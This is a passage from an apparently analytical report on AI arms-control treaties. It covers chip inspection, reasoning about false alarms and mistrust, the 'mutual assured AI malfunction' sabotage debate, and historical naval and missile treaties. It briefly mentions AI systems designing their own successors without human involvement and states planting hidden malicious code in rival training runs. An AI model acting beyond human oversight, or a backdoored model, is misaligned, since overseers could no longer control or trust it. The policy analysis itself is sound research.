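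AI deployment, the use of a trained system, fits the worst group more clearly. The same model can answer customers' questions and sort intelligence reports. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring its use requires knowing about every copy.

Inspectors can count warships or missile launchers, but an armed drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one with a human operator. A rule keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions might be easier to verify because nuclear weapons have few uses, but inspecting nuclear command systems could also reveal much about other military systems. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces' command systems, for example, includes nuclear command among its priorities, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

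### What AI inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart survey methods for checking where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a state has submitted the right model for testing. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The table gives their November 2024 assessment, which assumes strong political support for an agreement.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2024 |
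|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | How many chips exist and where they should be | Tracking of chips and their supply chain needs an early start |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and remain there | Possible at once if states grant access |
| Location devices on chips | A chip's approximate location, without a visit | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
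| Records of computation, with samples run again | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Needs a data centre that all parties trust |
| Limits on connections between chips | That the chips can't take part efficiently in a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology and physical access |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work, without exposing the details | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
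| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects, research practices, false declarations | Has strong precedents in other fields |

A state's own intelligence services could add evidence about undeclared sites and projects without its rival's permission. This would avoid the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, but it is hard to know how much the services would miss.

The simplest methods reveal the least about what the chips are doing. A register and a visit can confirm that 10,000 chips are in a building, but not whether they are training a forbidden model. Re-running samples of the work would show more, but it would also give inspectors access to commercial or military secrets unless they did it on computers that everyone trusted. Secure processors are attractive because they might show whether a state is complying and reveal little else. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they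 discuss need years of research and development before they could be used.

Testing models is also difficult. Secure hardware could run only the tests that both sides had approved and keep the model and the tests secret, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Even a secure test might not measure the right thing, because researchers do not yet know how to test reliably for many important properties of AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with nuclear inspections, in which trained experts can independently check physical measurements. They find no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Research into the internal workings of neural networks may eventually help, but it does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

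### How mistrust changes the meaning of evidence

Suppose inspectors report a suspicious sign, such as a data centre using far more electricity than its declared work seems to need. The sign appears in 90% of cases when a state is cheating and in 10% when it is innocent. How likely is it that this state is cheating?

The chance that a state showing a suspicious sign is cheating depends on how likely cheating seemed before the sign was reported. Suppose 90% of cheating states and 10% of innocent states show the sign. If the rival government had put the chance of cheating at 5%, then out of 1,000 such cases it would expect 50 cheating states and 950 innocent ones. The sign would appear in 45 of the cheating states and 95 of the innocent ones, so 32% of the states showing it would be cheating. If the government had started at 30%, it would expect the sign from 270 cheating states and 70 innocent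 ones, and the chance of cheating would be 79%.

A government that retaliates when it thinks cheating is more likely than not could respond differently to the same evidence, depending on how much it already mistrusts the other state. It might wait if it initially put the chance of cheating at 5%, but retaliate if it started at 30%. A clash at sea could raise its initial estimate from 5% to 30% even if the other state had changed nothing in its data centres.

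Innocent states may also struggle to prove their innocence. Suppose a government initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. If it looks for a sign that cheating usually produces and doesn't find it, its estimate would fall to about 5%. But if it thinks the rival hides things so well that the sign would appear in only 15% of true cases, its estimate would fall only to 29%. Something similar happened with Iraq in 2002. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence based its conclusion that Iraq had continuing weapons programmes almost entirely on presumption, and that Iraq's record of concealment made the lack of direct evidence unsurprising.

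American officials also treated Iraq's refusal of full access as evidence of weapons. If Iraq would have refused 90% of the time with weapons and only 10% of the time without them, a refusal would justify raising the estimated chance that it had weapons from 30% to 79%. But a government that fears a coup has another reason to keep inspectors out of the leader's home. If Iraq would have refused 80% of the time even without weapons, the same refusal should have raised the estimate only to 33%. Some intelligence analysts did point out that Iraq might have refused out of fear for the regime. Officials could easily make the same mistake under an AI treaty, since a government might close a data centre to inspectors to protect military or intelligence secrets held there.

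### How an agreement can collapse when nobody cheats

Even rare false alarms accumulate. If a quarterly check wrongly suggests cheating 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years, or 20 checks, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If inspectors check ten data centres separately, with the same error rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% every quarter.

Ignoring alarms would make cheating safe, but punishing every alarm would sometimes end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The theory of repeated games with imperfect monitoring studies this choice. Suppose two states suspend their agreement for T quarters after an alarm and then return to it. As in the earlier repeated game, mutual restraint pays c = 3 per quarter, cheating pays d = 5 while it lasts, and the suspension pays p = 1. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a quarter when both comply, and h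 the chance when one cheats. The average payoff from complying is

v = p + (c−p) / [1 + δf(1−δ^T)/(1−δ)],

and neither state gains by cheating if

d − c ≤ δ(h−f)(1−δ^T)(v−p)/(1−δ).

The left side of the second condition is the immediate gain from cheating, which is 2 here, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra risk of suspension. The results below use δ = 0.9, f = 5% and h = 90%.

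| Response to an alarm | Average payoff if both comply | Expected loss from cheating for a quarter | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for one quarter | 2.91 | 1.46 | No |
| Suspend for two quarters | 2.84 | 2.68 | Yes |
| Suspend for eight quarters | 2.59 | 6.94 | Yes |
| End the agreement permanently | 2.38 | 10.55 | Yes |

When the punishment is long enough, neither state in this model cheats, so every alarm is false and both states know it. They must still suspend the agreement after an alarm, because a state that expected alarms to be excused would gain by cheating. If the punishment were permanent, a false alarm would end the agreement after five years on average. A two-quarter suspension deters cheating just as reliably and lets the agreement resume after a false alarm.

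The states can be more forgiving when monitoring is better. If only 30% of cheating triggers an alarm, the suspension has to last eight quarters to deter cheating. If alarms occur in 30% of quarters with cheating and 20% of quarters without it, even permanent termination isn't enough, because honest states already face a risk of termination and cheating adds too little to it. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they acknowledge that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain for this reason.

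States could also require alarms in two consecutive quarters before responding. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false response over five years from 64% to about 4%. But a state that cheats continuously would then face a response after 2.3 quarters on average instead of 1.1, and the delay makes cheating more attractive. Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since inspectors who misunderstand a data centre in March may misunderstand it again in June.

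A short suspension of the limits would do more lasting harm with AI than in the model, because any systems the states trained during the suspension would still exist after it ended. Answering a first alarm with questions and extra inspections, while keeping the limits in force, would be safer. After 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could raise such questions in a permanent commission. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes this commission among the bodies that states created to deal with compliance.

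### After detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the American arms control agency, argued that even clear evidence of cheating might not be enough. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he held that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he asked what those consequences would be.

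Iklé distinguished military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that also punish the cheat. Roberts explains that Iklé thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent. Suppose a cheat gains 10 if nobody notices, has an 80% chance of being caught, and ends up no worse off than before if caught. It then gains 2 on average, so it has a reason to try. The penalty for being caught would have to exceed 2.5 to make cheating a loss on average.

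Such a penalty also burdens the victim of the violation. Iklé thought governments had to show they were ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He expected little from world opinion, partly because people forget quickly. He also thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain and would probably need military measures to support them.

A government may have good reasons not to act when a rival breaks an agreement. The violation has already happened, a confrontation could endanger policies that seem more valuable than punishing it, and the rest of the agreement may still be useful. Publishing the evidence may also do harm. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that disclosure can make future cheating harder to detect or weaken other states' reasons to comply. In the case of AI, a government might have to reveal a source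 inside a rival's laboratory to persuade its allies that the laboratory had broken the treaty.

Evidence of a violation may not convince allies. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many of them that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. This failure, he says, damaged the credibility of later American accusations. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator, especially if the violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the NPT.

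The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This restraint differs from forgiveness in the repeated game, where both states know in advance how long the punishment will last, and it lasts just long enough to deter. If a government improvises an excuse after each violation, its rival learns that the next one may also go unpunished.

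Iklé's two kinds of response are harder to separate in AI. The victim's obvious way to restore the balance is to resume its own training, but that would leave the cheat's new system in place, and the victim might still not catch up. It would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so the threat to respond may not be credible, as in the riskier version of Gan's model.

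## Models of how a failing agreement leads to sabotage or war

A state that thinks its rival is about to break out of an AI agreement could resume its own training, sabotage the rival's AI projects, or start a war before the rival grows stronger.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fight because of a commitment problem, which James Fearon described in 1995 and Robert Powell later analyzed further. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms in future, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to. Its rival may prefer to fight while the rival still has a good chance of winning. This can cause a war even if neither side is bluffing or mistaken.

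Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 to each of them. In a war today, A would have a 70% chance of winning all of it. After B makes a breakthrough in AI, A's chance would fall to 30%. Each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins.

Fighting now is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to A. After the breakthrough, B could expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a war, so it would refuse any settlement that gave it less. That leaves at most 45 for A, so A fights now. B would promise A 60 to avoid this war, but after the breakthrough it would have no reason to keep the promise.

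If A's later chance of winning were 45% instead, B could expect only 40 from a later war. A could then get up to 60 by waiting, so a settlement would be possible. In general, A fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes. The fall is 40 points in the first case and 25 in the second, and the combined cost is 30 in both.

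The costs in this condition are A's cost of fighting now and B's cost of fighting later. The two can differ greatly if the breakthrough changes how much damage A can do.

| Case | A's chance of winning, now and later | A's cost of war now | B's cost of war later | A's payoff from fighting now | The most A could get by waiting | Does A fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 70%, 30% | 15 | 15 | 55 | 45 | Yes |
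| Smaller shift | 70%, 45% | 15 | 15 | 55 | 60 | No |
| Both sides keep their nuclear deterrents | 70%, 30% | 60 | 60 | 10 | 90 | No |
| B's breakthrough disarms A | 70%, 5% | 60 | 2 | 10 | 7 | Yes |

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that even a large shift in power gives A no reason to fight. But if the breakthrough would let B disable A's nuclear forces, A might fight a very destructive war now because it expects to be helpless later. Whether A has a reason to fight therefore depends largely on whether AI could make a disarming strike possible, which Fearon doubts.

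The calculation also assumes that B can't offer A anything before the breakthrough. If the breakthrough were years away, B could let A have all the disputed benefits in the meantime. In the first case, this would satisfy A if the period before the breakthrough made up at least 18% of the total value at stake. If the breakthrough is only months away, B probably can't offer enough.

A limit on AI capabilities avoids the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. The problem returns when the limit fails, and a promise from the state gaining power about how it would use that power is a poor substitute. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine any step the United States could take before gaining a decisive advantage that would still bind it afterwards. One possibility is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments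 and to block the creation of successors without this safeguard. Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept this constraint. China would also have to verify that the safeguard worked, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### From a dispute to an attack

Here is an invented example of how a dispute could lead to an attack. States A and B have a treaty that caps AI training and opens large data centres to inspectors. Their warships collide in a disputed strait, and both recall their ambassadors. A's analysts reread an old report of unexplained electricity use at one of B's data centres and find it more suspicious than before. B expects sanctions and gives four months' notice that it will leave the treaty.

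A's government asks how soon B could build a dangerous system once the limits end. Its analysts estimate between three months and two years, and cautious officials plan for three months. They order a cyberattack on B's training software and cooling equipment because it would do limited damage and A could deny responsibility. B restores its work from backups, moves its remaining chips to a military base and retaliates against A's data centres. A must then choose between accepting B's lead and attacking with missiles.

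The crisis could have ended at several points. B may have given notice only as a bargaining threat, and A's analysts could have asked for an extra inspection of the suspicious data centre.

The notice period gives the two governments four months to talk, but it also gives A a deadline for attack. Until the period ends, inspectors can tell A where B's chips are. After that, the inspectors leave and B can disperse the chips. If A thinks an attack would have an 80% chance of working in the fourth month but only 40% in the sixth, it has a strong reason not to let the talks continue past the fourth month. B may foresee this and hide some of its chips before it gives notice.

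A longer notice period would only postpone the deadline. Keeping inspectors in place for a year after the limits lapse might help more, because A would still have information about B when B became free to train. B might refuse if it thought A would use the inspections to choose targets.

An unrelated war would also make an attack easier to consider. Delaney notes that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. Chinese leaders would then be deciding whether to add data centres to the targets of an existing war, rather than whether to start a war over them.

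### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to disable a rival's AI project if the rival might gain sole control of superintelligence or lose control of it. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

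Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) they threaten to attack first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build a more stable system based on verification.

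*Superintelligence Strategy* gives priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. It argues that this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The threat of sabotage can prevent this only if rivals can see the project and disable it, their threats are believable, and the exchange of attacks stays limited. Critics have disputed each of these premises.

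### Seeing a rival's project

Frontier AI development needs enormous data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign intelligence services to learn what happens inside. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could build data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Even a rival that could see the project might misjudge how dangerous the resulting system would be.

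*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025.

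Governments may consider it much worse to miss a breakout than to attack by mistake. Suppose a missed breakout does 90 units of harm, a mistaken attack does 10, and an attack would certainly work. A government should then attack if it thinks the chance of a breakout is above 10%. In the earlier example, unexplained electricity use alone raised a fairly trusting government's estimate from 5% to 32%, well above that threshold. Arnold fears that each side would understand this about the other and try to strike first.

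Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that states would fear a secret breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clearer warnings might prevent some mistakes. This is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM creates the fear. But preparing sabotage in advance could still increase the danger by giving officials less time to discover an error before they act on it.

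David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an intelligence recursion might proceed too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections such a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

Even a slow recursion might have no clear beginning, because AI systems can take over research gradually. A rival may therefore never find a good moment to say that the developer has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise limits. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks might provoke a nuclear response. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is also easier to avoid attacking a power grid than to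 know which improvement in AI research will alarm another government.

### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to sabotage because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile, and they think a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but the effort would slow its research.

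Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developer can restart from an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way because different companies run different hardware at many sites, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power.

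If each successful attack delayed a project by six months, the attacker would have to succeed twice a year just to prevent further progress, and the developer would learn from each attack. In AI crisis exercises Abecassis has seen, players regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. He cautions that this is a small sample.

Missiles could do more damage, but Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions the possibility of exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which could damage data centres and the power grid across a wide area. Such an attack might set AI development back by years, but few people would regard it as limited.

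Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to make a rival doubt its own AI. According to Delaney, China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the resulting systems for sensitive military purposes, even if it could find nothing wrong with them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it cannot stop a determined rival. It would raise the cost of a dangerous project and might push the developer towards safer methods. If the rival kept going and fortified its data centres, other states would learn something about its intentions. But a peaceful developer that expected sabotage would fortify its data centres too, so rivals could easily misread its intentions.

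### Making the threat believable

A state may hesitate to sabotage a rival that could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat because earlier "final warnings" from China had led to little action, as Delaney notes.

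The threat may fail even if China intends to carry it out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that stops its AI programme under threat loses much the same thing as one that waits for an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Iklé similarly argues that a state has little to fear from cheating if the only punishment is losing what it gained.

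Threatening other targets as well would expose the rival to greater harm. But Abecassis warns that this would replace a fairly stable strategy, making the project fail, with a more dangerous one, punishing the country that runs it. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer attacks that start small and escalate, which would show that a state was serious and give its rival chances to stop. They expect governments to accept such attacks more readily as they learn more about superintelligence, much as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction.

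Delaney's rough personal estimates start with about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Even someone who considers MAIM fairly plausible at each step might therefore doubt that it would restrain the United States.

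### Keeping the exchange limited

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. They want each side to make clear in advance that it is ready to sabotage dangerous projects, so that the other doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They also suggest building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

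Remote sites would not solve the problem of dual-use data centres, which serve both civilian and military purposes. An attack on a data centre used to train AI, process bank payments and plan military supplies could disrupt all three. Even if the attacker meant only to stop the training run, the victim would have to respond to the damage it could see. Delaney warns that such attacks may look more escalatory than intended because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

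Cyber operations are also easy to misread. The access needed to monitor a training run may be the same access needed to sabotage it. If A finds B's software in its data centres during a crisis, A may be unable to tell whether B is checking compliance or preparing for war. Arnold adds that spying on a project to judge its progress may also give the spying country the secrets it needs to catch up.

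The danger would be greater if the attack affected nuclear command. Specialists such as James Acton use "entanglement" to mean links between nuclear and conventional forces that could draw either into a conflict over the other. If a data centre helped process missile warnings as well as train AI, its sudden failure could make the victim fear a nuclear attack. Keeping nuclear command and warning systems away from frontier training sites would reduce this danger, but armed forces have reasons to connect them, as the Pentagon's plan for linked command systems shows.

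Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. In the Cold War, each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither had to act quickly on an uncertain warning. Under MAIM, states would have to act before the danger had fully appeared. In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous, since frightened states would attack without an agreed escalation ladder or a shared understanding of what had provoked them.

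Deniable attacks make it harder to judge whether states will hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if it never learns who was responsible. But the victim may then blame the wrong country. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that uncertainty about who carried out an attack also weakens the threat of retaliation, so a state may think it can attack without being punished.

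### Whether threats of sabotage help an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead to agreements that states can enforce. They argue that rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect a violation and stop it from succeeding. The threat could also pressure a reluctant state to accept inspections, which would gradually replace spying. Some draft treaties also allow action against violators.

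Abecassis finds this argument circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM it must first use the threat to obtain inspections. He would still use threats, but direct them at earlier and more visible activities, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. An attacker would then have more time and better evidence, but limits on these activities would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

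The repeated game from earlier in the report can show both effects of a threat. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint held there if inspectors could detect cheating within six quarters. If the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff after detection from 1 to 0, restraint can hold even when detection takes eight quarters, so the threat strengthens the agreement.

But suppose the same threat also makes an accidental collapse more likely, for instance because one side mistakes spying for the start of an attack. If the chance of collapse in each quarter rises from 8% to 13%, the discount factor falls to about 0.85, and restraint survives a lag of at most five quarters. The agreement is then weaker than it was without the threat, because even this small increase in risk outweighs the benefit of harsher punishment. Nobody knows how large the increase would be in practice, which is one reason the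 dispute over MAIM is hard to settle.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for pledges alone to be enough, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than restricting the pace of progress.

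Some of this advice could make a treaty harder to verify. Mazarr recommends concealing and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that no one can destroy it in a first strike, but inspectors need to know where the chips are. This is Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because data centres that are easy to monitor are usually easy to attack.

Mazarr is less worried about sudden attacks partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps. If no single step gives either side a decisive advantage, neither has much reason to strike. But he acknowledges that leaders might believe otherwise and act on that belief.

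### How often states fight preventive wars

States have rarely fought preventive wars against major powers, at least since the invention of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the Americans had the bomb. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but the United States did not do so, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. States have been more willing to attack weaker states without nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

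Cases from before nuclear weapons existed are less reassuring. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia would soon become too strong to defeat, and many historians think this made them more willing to go to war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected its position to worsen.

The nuclear record suggests that war over an AI agreement is unlikely as long as both sides can still destroy each other. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might remove that ability, because no state has yet faced such a threat from a rival's breakthrough. It is also a poor guide to sabotage, which states can carry out secretly and at much lower risk. An agreement could therefore collapse into repeated cyberattacks without leading to war.

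Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also conclude that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The commitment problem may explain this, since a state that already had AGI might expect a war to do it little harm now but much more once its rival had AGI too. If they are right, MAIM concentrates on the less likely attacker. An agreement could be in the most danger when the leading state has a large advantage and sees its rival about to catch up.

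## Treaties between great powers: warships, missile defences, missiles and warheads

If the models are right, worse relations should weaken an arms treaty, because each side cares less about a future it may not reach and interprets ambiguous evidence more harshly. Between 1922 and 2010, the great powers made several treaties limiting weapons they might have used against each other, and their record only partly fits this prediction. One treaty ended while its two parties were on good terms, and one set of limits survived some of the worst years of the Cold War.

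### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV of their treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For the three largest navies, this was a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new capital ships for ten years.

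The treaty survived a loophole, disputes over closing it, and some cheating. It had a separate ceiling for aircraft carriers but let each navy build any number of other warships of up to 10,000 tons, so navies built large cruisers of that size. Britain and the United States, though friendly, tried and failed to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused that part. Italy and Japan also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and Japan's Mogami class was much heavier than the 8,500 tons Japan declared.

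The greater strain came from Japanese politics. Many naval officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1930 the naval staff accused the government of accepting the London limits against the staff's advice. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi, that November, and naval officers helped murder a later prime minister, Inukai, in 1932. Japan had meanwhile seized Manchuria. By 1934 opponents of the limits controlled naval policy, and Japan demanded the same ceiling for every navy, which Britain and the United States refused.

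Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, so it lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty limiting the size of ships but not their total tonnage. Japan stayed out and in 1937 began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The other three raised their size limit in 1938.

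Article XXI of the treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, and let any party request one earlier if circumstances had changed its naval security. Article XXII let a state at war suspend most of its duties until the fighting ended, if it told the others that the emergency required this. The treaty thus settled how war would affect it, a question the Vienna Convention later left open for treaties in general. Japan used neither article to escape the ratio, because it wanted a permanent change and a wartime suspension would not have given it one.

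The closest AI equivalent is a cap on the size of training runs. Developers would probably put more effort into what the cap did not limit, such as smaller runs, better algorithms or more computation when a model is in use, much as the navies turned to cruisers. Cruisers could not do a battleship's job, but an AI system that stays under the cap might eventually do everything the cap was meant to prevent.

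Warships also take much longer to build than data centres. The *Yamato* took four years, so two years' notice of withdrawal gave Japan's rivals ample time to respond before it had new battleships. Finke estimates that a frontier data centre takes months, and a state leaving a training cap might already own all the chips it needed. Small violations also mattered less at sea, because 1,000 extra tons on a cruiser could not decide a war.

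### The ABM Treaty

An effective defence against missiles can be dangerous between nuclear powers. The state that has it might attack first, expecting to intercept the few missiles its victim has left, and its rival would want to build more missiles to get through. In May 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the Soviet Union and the United States to two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one area each. The treaty also banned defences based in space, at sea or in the air, and required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide interceptors.

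In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation but stayed in the treaty. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of Congress visit the unfinished site, and in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

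The treaty survived for six years despite a serious, publicly known breach. During that time, the Reagan administration also tried to reinterpret the text to permit tests of space-based defences. The United States could wait without much risk because the radar took years to build, satellites could monitor the work, and one radar would provide little defence without a large network of interceptors.

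The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended during a calmer period in relations between the United States and Russia. By the late 1990s, American officials were worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran, and many Republicans had long wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty forbade. Russia refused to amend the treaty. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, while Russia was helping the American campaign in Afghanistan. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two presidents signed a treaty to reduce their countries' deployed strategic warheads, and the withdrawal took effect three weeks later.

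The withdrawal was lawful and caused no crisis, but it had harmful consequences. Russia immediately declared itself free of START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The underlying dispute has continued. In May 2025, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*, China and Russia objected that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, undermined the balance between offence and defence.

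An AI agreement might similarly forbid systems that could protect a country from retaliation, for instance by finding hidden submarines or guiding a missile defence. A government might want to leave such an agreement because of a threat from a third country, but its main rival would still see the resulting systems as aimed at itself.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the nearest parallel to an undeclared data centre. Satellites might find the building, but they could not show what its computers were doing. Waiting six years for an admission, as happened with the radar, would be far riskier because a forbidden model could be finished within months. Tearing down a radar restores the earlier situation and other states can watch it happen, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model.

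### The SALT limits after 1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers in 1972 and a fuller treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. SALT II would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250, with lower limits for those carrying several warheads or cruise missiles.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. This was a clear case of linkage, since nothing about the missiles had changed. Yet the Carter administration said it would keep to the limits if the Soviet Union did too, and President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, adopted much the same policy.

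This informal restraint lasted through martial law in Poland, the shooting down of a South Korean airliner and the collapse of arms talks in 1983. In 1985 the Reagan administration retired a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a SALT ceiling. It dropped the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and went over the limit that November by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. Relations were improving by then, and Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had discussed deep nuclear cuts in Reykjavik a month earlier.

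Each side's satellites could count the other's silos and submarines without permission, so a diplomatic quarrel did not interrupt verification. The limits were also fairly generous. Both states could modernize their forces within them, and neither expected to gain much from a sudden increase. The Soviet Union never made the reductions that ratification would have required, so SALT is better evidence that states will stay near their existing force levels than that they will keep cutting during a crisis.

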